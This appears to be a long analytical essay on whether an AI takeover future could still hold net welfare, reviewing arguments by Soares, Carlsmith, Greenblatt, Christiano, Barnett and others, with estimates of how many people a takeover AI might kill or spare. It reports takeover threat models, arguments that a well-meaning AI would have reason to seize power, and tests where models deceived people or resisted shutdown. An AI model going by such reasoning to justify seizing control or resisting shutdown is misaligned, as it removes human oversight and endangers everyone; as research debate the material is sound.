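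Soares made a related argument in 2023, aimed at people who think it parochial to want AIs to share human values. He would be delighted by a future full of strange minds having their own sort of fun. But he argues that wanting such minds to flourish is itself a human value, broader than a taste for vanilla ice cream but just as human. People might wish an alien ant queen well, but that wouldn't make her wish them well in return. An AI will have this concern only if something instills it. Soares claims only that the concern doesn't arise automatically, which he separates from the claim that it is hard to instill. For instance, if humans became generous partly because helping others benefited them, training AIs in settings that reward cooperation might easily instill some of the same concern.

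The strongest reply to fragility is that the argument for it seems to apply to humans too. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to have messy tangles of drives, and their eventual goals to depend on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but not odd goals, so the AIs could end up with almost any goals. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to people. Human minds are messy too, and two people who both want to maximize pleasure could settle on slightly different kinds of hedonium, each nearly worthless to the other. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, and perhaps not even themselves if reading a new book had slightly changed their values.

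Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. This could mean that fragility is weaker than it looks, and that AIs might also do better than expected. It could also mean that humans are similar enough to one another to avoid the problem. AIs might not avoid it, because they differ from humans much more than humans differ from one another. In his later review, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that hard optimization of a slightly wrong long-term goal would leave a world with roughly no value. He makes an exception for goals that give real weight to something exactly right.

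### Good enough to outweigh the accidents

Yudkowsky judges the futures in his examples by everything humans care about. If only welfare counts, some of them look better. A mind that repeats one perfect experience forever is close to what people mean by hedonium, and so is a mind that only feels as if it has found love. Carlsmith says some of his friends would endorse both. Only Yudkowsky's example without consciousness certainly contains no welfare. Someone who thinks a good life also needs friendship, knowledge or freedom will rate these futures lower, but an AI could lose much of human morality and still create an enormous amount of happiness.

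Under the dilution argument, deliberately created happiness could also outweigh the byproducts in a future far worse than utopia. In the running example, a future only 1/100,000 as good as the best one would match the byproducts. If an AI kept a crude idea of happiness, the minds it designed might be only 1% as happy as the best possible ones, but they would still score 10 per unit of computation. If it gave them 1% of its resources, they would add 0.1, which is ten times the byproduct suffering. Even if Yudkowsky is right that nearly all the potential value would be lost, deliberate happiness could still determine whether the balance was positive.

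An aversion to suffering might tolerate distortion better than a wish for happiness. In his review, Carlsmith compares recognizing cats in photographs with producing the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is good enough for the first task but may give bizarre results in the second. He argues from this that an AI could reliably refuse to seize power without having perfect values. The same reasoning should apply to an AI that takes over but dislikes creating minds in pain. It would only need to recognize suffering well enough to reject most worker designs that involve it. That would produce no optimized value, but it might remove most of the byproduct suffering. However, the AI's workers could be so unlike humans and animals that its idea of suffering would miss them.

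Kindness toward people is also different from wanting to fill the universe with happiness. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that a total utilitarian with unlimited power has much the same reason to kill everyone as a paperclip maximizer does, since human bodies are a very inefficient way to produce pleasure. A nice person who woke up on a planet of peaceful paperclip makers would mostly leave them alone. An AI that kept human niceness might therefore spare the people it found and do nothing for welfare in the empty galaxies. An AI that kept the utilitarian's goal but not the niceness could kill everyone and then create more happiness than any human civilization.

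### Which goal gets the galaxies

An AI with several goals has to decide how to divide its resources among them. A goal has linear value if each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Paperclips are like this for a paperclip maximizer, and happy lives are for a total utilitarian. Imagine an AI that has both goals and adds them up:

total = 1.01 × star systems used for paperclips + 1.00 × star systems used for happy minds.

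Each star system that the AI switches from happy minds to paperclips raises the total by 0.01, so it switches all of them. It devotes no resources to welfare, even though it cares about welfare almost as much as about paperclips. If the weights were reversed, it would make no paperclips. A tiny difference in training could therefore determine whether the universe is filled with happy minds or paperclips.

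Diminishing returns would lead to a split. If each doubling of resources is worth the same as the one before, the value of a goal grows with the logarithm of what the AI spends on it, and the total becomes

total = a × ln(star systems used for paperclips) + b × ln(star systems used for happy minds).

The best division of the universe is then in proportion to the weights a and b. If concern for welfare has 1% of the total weight, 1% of the universe goes to welfare, which is a thousand times the break-even share in the running example.

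If only the concern for welfare has diminishing returns, welfare gets a much smaller share of resources. Suppose the AI values each star system of paperclips at 1 and n systems of happy minds at w × ln(n). An additional system of happy minds is then worth about w ÷ n, so the AI stops adding them when n reaches w. If w is a million, the AI devotes a million star systems to happy minds whether it controls a billion systems or 10^22. In the larger universe that is one part in 10^16, far too little to match the byproducts. If instead welfare is linear and everything else has diminishing returns, nearly everything goes to happy minds. At this scale, how quickly the AI's concern for welfare diminishes matters more than how strong it is initially.

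An AI might settle conflicts between its goals by bargaining instead of adding them up. Its drives might actually bargain, or the AI might treat them as if they did. In Nash bargaining, a standard model, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Two linear goals with equal bargaining power would each get half, because an equal split gives the largest product. A goal with 1% of the bargaining power would get 1%. If Soares is right that powerful AIs will start out as tangles of drives, a weak concern for welfare could end up with a lasting share or with nothing, depending on how the AI reconciles them.

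Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains why two parties with linear goals usually gain little from trading with each other. Each goal has its own most efficient use of matter, and a compromise between the two uses tends to serve both goals poorly. The exception is a hybrid good, Forethought's term for something that serves both goals at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might agree to create beings who are blissful and wise.

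Happy workers could be a hybrid good for an AI that wants paperclips. If a worker would mine equally well whether it mostly felt good or mostly felt bad, even a tiny concern for welfare would be enough for the AI to choose the happy design, since doing so wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips. A concern too weak for the AI to devote any resources to welfare alone could thus change the byproducts from suffering to happiness.

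### One ninth of what?

In 2024 Greenblatt estimated how much value AI goals might produce. He compared it with the value he would achieve if he were in control, judged by the values he would hold after careful reflection. He guessed that "human control vs me control only loses like 1/3 of the value". He added that he is "probably less into AI values on reflection", so "it's more like 1/9 of the value (putting aside trade)".

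He almost certainly means that a ninth remains under AI control. If AI control lost only a ninth, it would be better than human control, and he has just said that he likes AI values less. It is less clear whether human control loses a third or keeps a third. An AI would achieve one sixth as much as humanity in the first case and one third as much in the second. The second reading would also explain the ninth, since it is a third of a third. He called the numbers "incredibly unconfident".

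Even a ninth is surprisingly high if human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, but Greenblatt doubts that they are. He thinks a fairly broad range of values would lead to results he liked, and that small differences aren't that bad. If he mostly values welfare, a ninth of the best future would score about 111 in the running example, or roughly 11,000 times the byproduct suffering.

The ninth could easily be an average over very different outcomes. Discussing what an AI might want for its own sake, Greenblatt mostly expected "approximately no value with some chance of some value". An AI that had a one-in-nine chance of sharing his values completely, and otherwise made nothing he cared about, would also average a ninth. In eight out of nine such futures there would be no optimized value, and the balance of good and bad would still depend on the byproducts. The average is useful for comparing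 takeover with human control, but much less useful for predicting what a particular takeover would look like.

Greenblatt also warns against inferring the values of an AI that has seized power from the models people talk to every day, because such an AI is not typical. Its developers evidently failed to give it values that would have stopped it. Suppose training instills human values well in half of all powerful AIs and badly in the other half, and that 1% of the first half and 20% of the second would seize power. About 95% of the AIs that seized power would come from the badly trained half. The reader who described the simulated admirers argued similarly that getting an AI to care about humans in a way that survives hard optimization would take so much success at alignment that there would probably be no takeover.

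An AI's takeover is good evidence that it had no strong aversion to taking power, but weaker evidence that it didn't care about welfare. Carlsmith argues that even an AI with perfect long-term goals would have a reason to take over if it easily could, since it would expect to run the universe better than humans. An AI with a strong, linear concern for happiness would have a motive to seize the galaxies. If 10% of the well-trained AIs seized power instead of 1%, a third of the AIs that took over would have kept human values well. The selection effect is therefore stronger if people mostly teach AIs to obey and respect limits than if they mostly teach them to want good outcomes.

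### Measuring what current models prefer

Current models give some evidence about which human concerns survive training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions, with the options in both orders, to estimate the probability of each choice.

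They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much a model values each outcome, that would explain all its choices together. In their model the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μx with variance σx², and the probability that the AI prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 using the bell curve. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half. The fit improved as models got larger. The largest had circular preferences, such as parrots over money, money over travel and travel over parrots, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, for example which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

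To compare lives and wellbeing, the researchers varied the quantities. For each good they fitted a curve of the form

utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b,

and worked out how many units of one good the model would exchange for another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. If someone asks it directly, the same model may deny that it ranks nationalities at all.

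These ratios may overstate the underlying preferences. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in their b values divided by a. For a difference of 0.5, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to 1 with a slope of 1, and about 12 to 1 with a slope of 0.2. The preference for one country over the other is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the model hardly responds to how many people die. A large ratio can therefore come from weak sensitivity to numbers as well as from a strong preference for a nationality. Weak sensitivity would still be a distortion, and a worrying one in an AI that makes decisions about billions of lives.

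Forced choices can also make faint habits of phrasing look like values, because a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". Asking each question with the options in both orders removes some of this effect, but it also hides some instability. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time and appear indifferent, when its answers don't depend on the outcomes.

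The results still count against complete indifference, because the models' choices depend on lives and wellbeing in a fairly orderly way. GPT-4o even gave weight to the wellbeing of other AIs, which matters because most byproduct minds would be AIs. The way models misbehave is also evidence against complete indifference. Carlsmith observed in 2025 that when models deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they mostly did so for goals a human would recognize, such as being helpful or finishing a task. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue for a strange long-term goal of its own.

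It is much harder to say whether a later superintelligence would keep these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resembled one another more closely, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. Both findings suggest that some preferences might persist. But when the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, its political bias fell, including in scenarios outside the training. If retraining can change a model's preferences this way, years of further training or an AI's own reflection could also change them.

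The questions also involved far smaller quantities than an AI controlling the future would have to divide. We can't infer how GPT-4o's successor would divide 10^22 star systems from a logarithmic curve that describes how GPT-4o chooses between numbers of lives. Welfare would get a lasting share if every goal kept such a curve, but if the AI developed even one linear goal, it would devote nearly everything to that goal. Humans still controlled all 23 models, whereas the AI in question would have escaped control. If Greenblatt is right about selection, that AI would probably have kept less of human values than the 23 models have.

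## An AI whose own success may count as value

A paperclip maximizer doesn't care about anyone's welfare, but it may have welfare of its own. It wants paperclips, and once it controls the reachable universe it gets them. If getting what it wants is good for the AI, then it uses nearly all its resources to produce something good for somebody. People often do things on purpose without knowing everything that is true of their actions. Oedipus, for example, meant to marry Jocasta but didn't know she was his mother. Similarly, the AI makes paperclips on purpose, and this may be the same thing as making its own life go well, though it wouldn't think of its work that way. The dilution argument might then hold even in a future where nobody cares about welfare, because the AI's success could outweigh the byproducts.

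### What would be good for a paperclip maximizer

Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for anyone and only pain is bad. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) traces a common objection, that real accomplishments matter as well as pleasure, to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Preference theorists, also called desire theorists, think that someone's life goes well when they get what they want. The two theories usually agree about people, who mostly want things they enjoy. They disagree about a mother who hopes her missing son is alive. If he is alive and she never finds out, she has what she wanted but feels no better.

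Suppose a paperclip maximizer fills 10^22 star systems with paperclips, as it planned. Under hedonism, the paperclips themselves don't matter, so if the AI feels nothing, its success adds no value. If it enjoys watching the total rise, the enjoyment counts, but it would count just as much if a broken sensor made the AI believe in paperclips that didn't exist. The AI could also succeed and be miserable, if distress about losing access to distant galaxies kept it working. Under the preference theory, the success is good for the AI whatever it feels, as long as it really has preferences.

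That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that most of the main philosophical theories of desire don't require consciousness. On the most popular kind, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They apply this to a character in a simulated town, run by a language model, whose description includes the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invites every resident and asks what activities they would like. If the character wants a party, then a machine that rearranges galaxies to make paperclips surely wants paperclips. The hedonic theory of desire is one exception, because it defines wanting something as being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening. If that theory is right, an AI without feelings wants nothing, and its success has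 no value on either theory of welfare.

Wanting things may still not be enough to have welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a being can have wellbeing without consciousness, but *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes a dispute over whether desires alone would support strong claims to welfare. Corporations are a useful comparison. In his 2018 post on unaligned AI, Christiano imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing profit. Tomasik, in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, observes that companies act like agents pursuing goals, and that economists model firms and consumers with similar mathematics. Yet he doesn't care about corporations apart from the people in them. He is more inclined to care about unfeeling aliens, and suspects this is only because he can more easily imagine being one. Being easier to imagine is a weak reason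 for attributing welfare to a paperclip maximizer but not to PepsiCo.

### Why a utilitarian might not mind who wins

In a 2024 essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer human control of the future. Total utilitarians don't mind whether welfare belongs to humans or AIs, and AIs will probably satisfy their own preferences whether or not those match human ones. Alignment therefore changes which preferences are satisfied, but not obviously how much satisfaction there is. Alignment would matter more if it made future minds more likely to be conscious or to want to create happy beings, but Barnett doubts both.

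He notes that many people believe both octopuses and humans are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different animals, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. He also expects that whether AI workers are conscious will depend on which design is most efficient, and that design should be much the same whether their employer is a human or an AI.

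Few humans seem to want to create happy beings. People mostly bring conscious creatures into existence for other purposes, such as food. In an earlier post, Barnett cited 2019 figures in which the median American household devoted 3.1% of its spending to gifts and charity. An AI trained on human writing would pick up human moral ideas, so it might be about as utilitarian as people, or more so. If alignment made a small human population extraordinarily rich, total welfare might even be lower than in a civilization of far more AIs that each had less to spend.

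Barnett calls the value of alignment "plausibly approximately neutral" for total utilitarians, but he supports it for the sake of people alive now and doesn't conclude that AI takeover would be good. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he says he would value satisfying an advanced AI's preferences for their own sake, even if he disagreed with its values. His case is most persuasive for a large society of conscious AIs and much weaker for a lone maximizer that may feel nothing.

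### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt replied in the comments with a version of the dilution argument. He thought consumption by humans and by AIs was "negligible relative to the expected amount of compute spent on optimized goodness". On this view, the amount of value depends mainly on who would pay for the goodness. Even if most humans never would, Greenblatt suggested that those who cared about using vast amounts of computation could buy it from those who didn't. In his example, people with broadly utilitarian aims hold 10% of resources and people competing for status hold the rest. That 10% share is 10,000 times the break-even share in the running example.

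Barnett answered that consumption can be optimized too. If an AI gives itself an extremely intense pleasant experience for selfish reasons, that experience is worth as much as the same one created by a philanthropist. He is right about that, but Greenblatt pointed out that selfish beings needn't want to create more beings. Ten billion blissful people among 10^22 star systems would be one person for every trillion systems. Greenblatt also thought that AIs trained by current methods would probably want certain outcomes in the world rather than experiences of their own.

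If hedonism is true, that last point badly damages Barnett's case, because an AI that wants paperclips and has no interest in its own pleasure will devote few resources to feeling good, even if it is conscious. On the preference theory, however, the AI's whole paperclip industry serves its preferences, so one could argue that the optimized share is close to 100%.

Greenblatt granted in another reply that a preference utilitarian might find the paperclip future good, perhaps substantially so, but he thought the same view would rank other futures many orders of magnitude higher. The AI might build workers with preferences of their own and never satisfy them. If the AIs were replicators that each wanted to make as many copies as possible, most would live at subsistence, without the resources to make even one. There might also be hardly anyone to satisfy, because systems less intelligent than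 a honeybee could do most of the work. The only view he could find that treats all these futures alike is that any use of resources is equally good if somebody wanted it at some point, which hardly anyone would accept on reflection.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a toy model in favor of human control. Suppose that there are a million possible sets of values, and that humans hold 1,000 of them in equal shares, including total utilitarianism. Human control then gives utilitarianism 1/1,000 of the resources. If an unaligned AI has S sets of values drawn at random, there is an S in 1,000,000 chance that utilitarianism is among them, and it would get a share of 1/S if it were. The expected share is

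(S ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ S) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000.

In the running example, the break-even share is a hundredth of the human share and ten times the AI's expected share. Barnett objected that the same reasoning should make people fear the next generation of humans, since utilitarianism didn't really exist as a cultural force 500 years ago. Shah agreed that drift between generations could be bad, but he expected future humans to have more in common with him than an AI would. He also thought some humans are utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure, pain and empathy. The model assumes the AI's values are random, so its conclusion is much weaker if training reliably passes on human moral ideas.

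### Christiano's good successor

In his post, Christiano treats unaligned AI as a possible backup plan in case alignment proves too hard. He warns against confusing whether an AI deserves compassion with whether people should be happy for it to get what it wants. A conscious AI could suffer, and so deserve protection, even if achieving its goals would waste the universe.

He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and aligned AI scores 1, the gamble is worth

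0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9,

so a good successor must deliver more than 90% of what an aligned AI would. That is a demanding test. Suppose that an aligned AI would achieve the full 1,000 in the running example. A paperclip maximizer whose satisfaction was worth a thousand times its byproduct suffering would still score only about 10.

His example of an AI that might pass is a simulated civilization. Its makers would start with a simulation of Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produced intelligent life and a civilization slightly less advanced than their own. Then they would show the simulated people the real world and hand it over. The simulated people could soon overtake their makers because they would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster. If every civilization did this when it faced a 10% risk of extinction, they would simply exchange homes. To stop ruthless civilizations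 from taking advantage, the makers could first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others.

Christiano calls the plan implausible and "completely insane", and uses it to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be acceptable. He doesn't discuss the harm to the simulated animals, which would go through the suffering of evolution again at each restart. The successors would be very unlike a paperclip maximizer. They would have evolved under pressures similar to those that shaped humans, and would presumably have feelings and some concern for one another.

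He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that humanity loses by building them. He said more thought could move the figure to 0% or to over 90%. The guess covers unaligned AIs in general, including any with aims as rich as an alien civilization's, so the 25% figure shouldn't be applied to an indifferent maximizer. He also doubted that accidental good experiences would add up to much, which suggests a far lower figure for such an AI.

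Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if a good successor were available, because people who keep control can think longer before they decide anything irreversible. Barnett told a commenter who made a similar point that favoring the human species in this way is arbitrary. He also argued that delay isn't neutral, since people who wait will die of old age and leave the world to a new generation.

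### How much one satisfied goal is worth

If the preference theory is right and the paperclip maximizer has welfare, its success is worth about as much as one very good life, assuming each individual counts once. To succeed, the AI may have killed eight billion people, most of whom wanted to go on living. A preference utilitarian would have to subtract their frustrated wishes from that value before considering any of the workers.

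Tomasik would give a preference more weight the more moments an agent holds it, so a being that wants something for a billion years counts for more than one that exists for a millisecond. An AI that wanted paperclips for ten billion years would have as many of these moments as 125 million people who lived to 80. If it thought a million times faster than a person, and faster thought meant more moments, it would match 125 trillion people. But one part in 10^30 of the AI's capacity could support 10^17 byproduct minds, and if they had human lifespans, their total would still be about a thousand times larger.

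The AI would probably run many copies of itself, but these might not add much welfare. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) treats two copies with the same commitments as having the same interests, at least if welfare depends on goals. A trillion identical maximizers would then share one interest in paperclips. If welfare depends on experience, each running copy may count separately. So the preference theory makes it easier for the AI to have some welfare, but possibly harder for it to have a lot. Under Tomasik's method, however, the copies would add a lot, because a trillion of them would hold the preference for a trillion times as many moments as one would.

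Tomasik compares a decision to an election among the parts of a brain, in which a preference is strong if the electorate is large and the result is lopsided. If preferences count by strength, wanting only one thing adds weight, because a paperclip maximizer with no competing drives always decides unanimously. But the electorate is whatever computation the AI uses to decide, and matter it has turned into paperclips is no longer part of that computation. If the AI ends up as a small caretaker mind in a universe of paperclips, its preference will weigh least when it is closest to complete success.

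For the AI's welfare to grow in proportion to the resources it uses, the measure of satisfaction would have to be something like the number of paperclips. The AI's choices can't supply that scale, because they stay the same if each utility u becomes

a × u + b, where a is positive.

The AI's success could score 1 or 10^40, depending on the scale. One way to fix the scale is to give every agent 0 for its worst possible outcome and 100 for its best. A universe of paperclips would then score 100 for the AI, the same as the best possible life for one person. Tomasik finds this rule unintuitive because a being that could only ever eat 62 or 63 cookies would have as much at stake as someone facing either a fulfilling life or torture. He would weigh preferences by intensity, but it is hard to see what intensity would mean for an AI with no feelings. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey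 of expert forecasts, questions whether welfare is comparable between humans and digital minds even when the digital minds have experiences.

Economists often measure preferences by what people would pay to satisfy them. This measure would give nearly all the weight to the AI's preferences, because it owns everything, and almost none to those of its workers. It is the easiest way to make the AI's success count in proportion to its resources, but it counts a future as good simply because the most powerful agent likes it.

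Preference theorists also disagree about whether creating a satisfied being is good. If it is, satisfying one paperclip maximizer is a very inefficient way to do good. Tomasik considers giving everyone the preference that 2 + 2 = 4, which is always satisfied. An agent trying to maximize satisfied preferences could fill the universe with small minds that had only this preference, and the value of the paperclip future would probably be negligible by comparison. The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that people have obligations to satisfy those who have preferences, but none to create satisfied beings. On his view, the AI's success would at best prevent the frustration that its failure would have caused, so a future containing only a perfectly satisfied paperclip maximizer would be no better than an empty one.

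## Surviving humans and rival AIs that keep a share

A paperclip maximizer that took over Earth would at first share it with eight billion people and perhaps other AIs, some with humane goals. If any of them survived and kept resources of their own, someone would still want lives to go well, and the dilution argument might hold even though the dominant AI was indifferent. Whether it does depends on how much they kept, which could be anything from one star to a large part of the reachable universe.

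### The price of leaving people alive

A completely indifferent AI would have several reasons to kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that living things contain energy the AI could use to expand faster, and that they would freeze anyway once it enclosed the Sun to collect its light. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a rival. Soares thinks taking humanity apart would be easier than guarding against that.

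Christiano replied that the AI would gain very little from killing humans, between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. Most of the gain would come from speed. An AI that industrialized as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate, and he guessed that keeping the planet habitable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Carl Shulman added that even several superintelligent guards per person wouldn't need much energy compared with the people themselves, so the AI could prevent a second superintelligence without killing anyone.

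Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research give similar figures. He thinks sparing people would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would reduce its long-run resources by well under a billionth. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as uploads might take about a trillionth. In a later comment, he said an AI could keep the delay short by expanding at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pausing while it moved people into them, and then continuing to expand.

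A billionth of 10^22 star systems is 10^13 systems, or about a hundred galaxies the size of the Milky Way. Some of Greenblatt's critics think the value of that many systems would outweigh a slight preference for living humans, just as the stronger of two linear goals would outweigh the weaker. Greenblatt answered that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives up small amounts of resources as the need arises without comparing this with everything else it could use them for. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

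### How Greenblatt reaches one in four

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because it cared a little or because somebody elsewhere would pay it. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be impatient, it might be in an industrial race with other AIs, or it might never get around to such a minor aim. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

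0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

or roughly 70%. He also gives a 30% chance to a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

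The AI might also want to kill people, or to change them so much that they would consider it as bad as death. Greenblatt gives that a 4% chance of causing extinction. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, he gives the takeover itself a 5% chance of doing so. Adding the three risks gives 24%, and treating them as independent gives 22%. He says about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is

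0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of humanity.

Greenblatt's 85% combines the AI's own concern for humans with compensation from distant benefactors. He later estimated these separately, putting about 35% on the AI caring enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, and about 75% on compensation being enough for an AI that responds to such offers. His optimism therefore depends more on the compensation than on the AI's kindness. If the two conditions are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to his original figure.

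The reader who described simulated admirers is less hopeful, giving 10–15% overall and only 1% to motives from training. As an example of such a motive, the reader describes an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would give them only what they needed to live. Even this may overstate its generosity, because if a year's delay lost it a billionth of 10^22 star systems, eight million stars would equal the loss from about 25 seconds of delay.

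Levin, who criticized Greenblatt's estimate in 2026, expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who learned that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin compares this to fatal plane crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around a third or a half. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies, because today's models tend to defy people while hallucinating or after slipping into a malicious persona. If an AI takes over, Levin expects it to kill about 89% of people on average.

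The point about resistance is persuasive for an AI that still has something to fear from humans, but weaker for one that could move everyone into shelters before the oceans warmed. The plane comparison is also a weak objection to Greenblatt, since his 50% is an average that includes a one-in-four chance of extinction, not a prediction that half of humanity will die.

### Would it care by a trillionth?

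Christiano and Soares argued in 2023 about whether an AI would have even a tiny amount of kindness. Christiano used the word to mean caring slightly about whether the weak agents that already exist get what they want. He thinks humans collectively would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on this. A trillionth of humanity's current resources is about $100 a year, and people would pay more than that to protect the environment, or even to treat fictional characters well.

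Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and evolution made them a little kind without anyone intending it. Christiano sees no good reason to expect a million times less kindness from AIs, which learn by imitating people and work in settings where people expect them to seem kind. He also thinks an AI with many messy preferences would be more likely to have a kind one. He wouldn't be surprised if the chance of no kindness at all were 50%, but he finds it absurd to be nearly certain of it.

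Soares replied that an AI could care about weak agents in many ways, most of which wouldn't help humans. It might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. If it wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if humans met a young alien civilization, they would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Likewise, an AI might have a trillionth of its resources to spare but use them on something it liked slightly better than humans.

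Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help someone would ask first, and would try something else if that person said the proposed help was as bad as murder. Soares shifted slightly toward this view and began to take seriously the possibility of an AI that would keep people around but warp them into something it preferred. Christiano seems right that sparing people takes much less understanding than giving them an ideal future, but he is generalizing from one species.

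Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that this kind of kindness would survive reflection. An AI that thought hard about helping others might see no reason to favor minds that happened to exist over better ones it could make. Its ideal human might be something optimized to produce internet text. Habryka suspects that he too, on reflection, would stop giving special weight to the beings alive in 2022. Christiano thinks very few people would go that far. Another participant argued that an agent with any kindness would avoid reflection that led to horrifying results. Habryka replied that the results would horrify him but not the AI.

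Like Carlsmith's total utilitarian, an AI that reasoned as Habryka describes could kill everyone alive and still create a great deal of happiness on purpose.

The cryptographer Wei Dai asked why an AI with a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of other human motives, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or having power over others. He thought he might prefer death to whatever an AI with a mixture of such motives would do to him. Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for humans that they would hate, and said he was disputing only the claim that it would be completely indifferent. Dai's objection is strong for anyone hoping to survive a takeover, but it matters much less for the overall balance. In the running example, a trillionth of resources spent on the most intense misery possible would score −0.000000001, a ten-millionth of the byproduct suffering.

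### One star among 10^22

The billionth in these estimates is what the AI gives up, not what humans receive. Most of it is star systems that the AI would reach too late because of the delay, which nobody gets. Greenblatt thinks that once people were safe, giving them a star would use up far less of the AI's resources than the delay had. But one star is only one part in 10^22 of the total. If the survivors used the whole star for optimized minds, the byproduct suffering in the running example would still be 10^17 times larger.

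A more generous AI might give survivors a billionth, or 10^13 star systems. They would probably use much of it to live well themselves. If ordinary good lives score 1 per unit of computation, the survivors' lives would add a billionth to the total, while the byproduct minds would subtract a hundredth. By the break-even formula, ordinary good lives would need as large a share of resources as the byproduct minds use. A billionth would be enough only if the AI used less than a billionth of its computation on minds that could feel, or if happy and unhappy byproduct minds almost canceled out.

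That could change if the AI let humans expand. To reach the break-even share of 1 in 100,000, humans would need 10^17 star systems, or about a million galaxies the size of the Milky Way, and they would have to use all of them for optimized minds. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive would have no reason to let them have so much. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs to learn a general respect for the boundaries of existing beings. An AI with that motive would leave humans alone but wouldn't want to create more of them, and it might confine them permanently to a small virtual world.

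Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that an AI would have a strong motive to keep people alive, meaning it would be willing to use a thousandth of all resources to do so. That is a hundred times the break-even share, but the AI would use only as much as the task required. If keeping people alive took a billionth of all resources, humans would get a billionth. For them to get more, the AI would also have to care about what they wanted to do with it.

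The survivors could do more good by using their reserve to improve the lives of the AI's workers. Suppose that they control a billionth of all resources, that byproduct minds use a hundredth, and that the AI would accept a design that made its workers happier if someone else supplied the extra resources. The reserve could cover the whole workforce as long as the new design increased the resources needed to run it by less than one part in ten million. If that changed the average welfare of byproduct minds from −1 to 1, the balance would improve by 0.02, which is 20 million times the improvement from using the same resources for ordinary good lives. The AI would have to let humans interfere with its workers, but it wouldn't have to give humans any galaxies.

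### How rivals divide a universe

Greenblatt's figures cover only futures in which AIs seize effectively all power. Several AIs might divide control instead, or one might reach a settlement with human governments. Each side's share would then depend on what it could do to the others.

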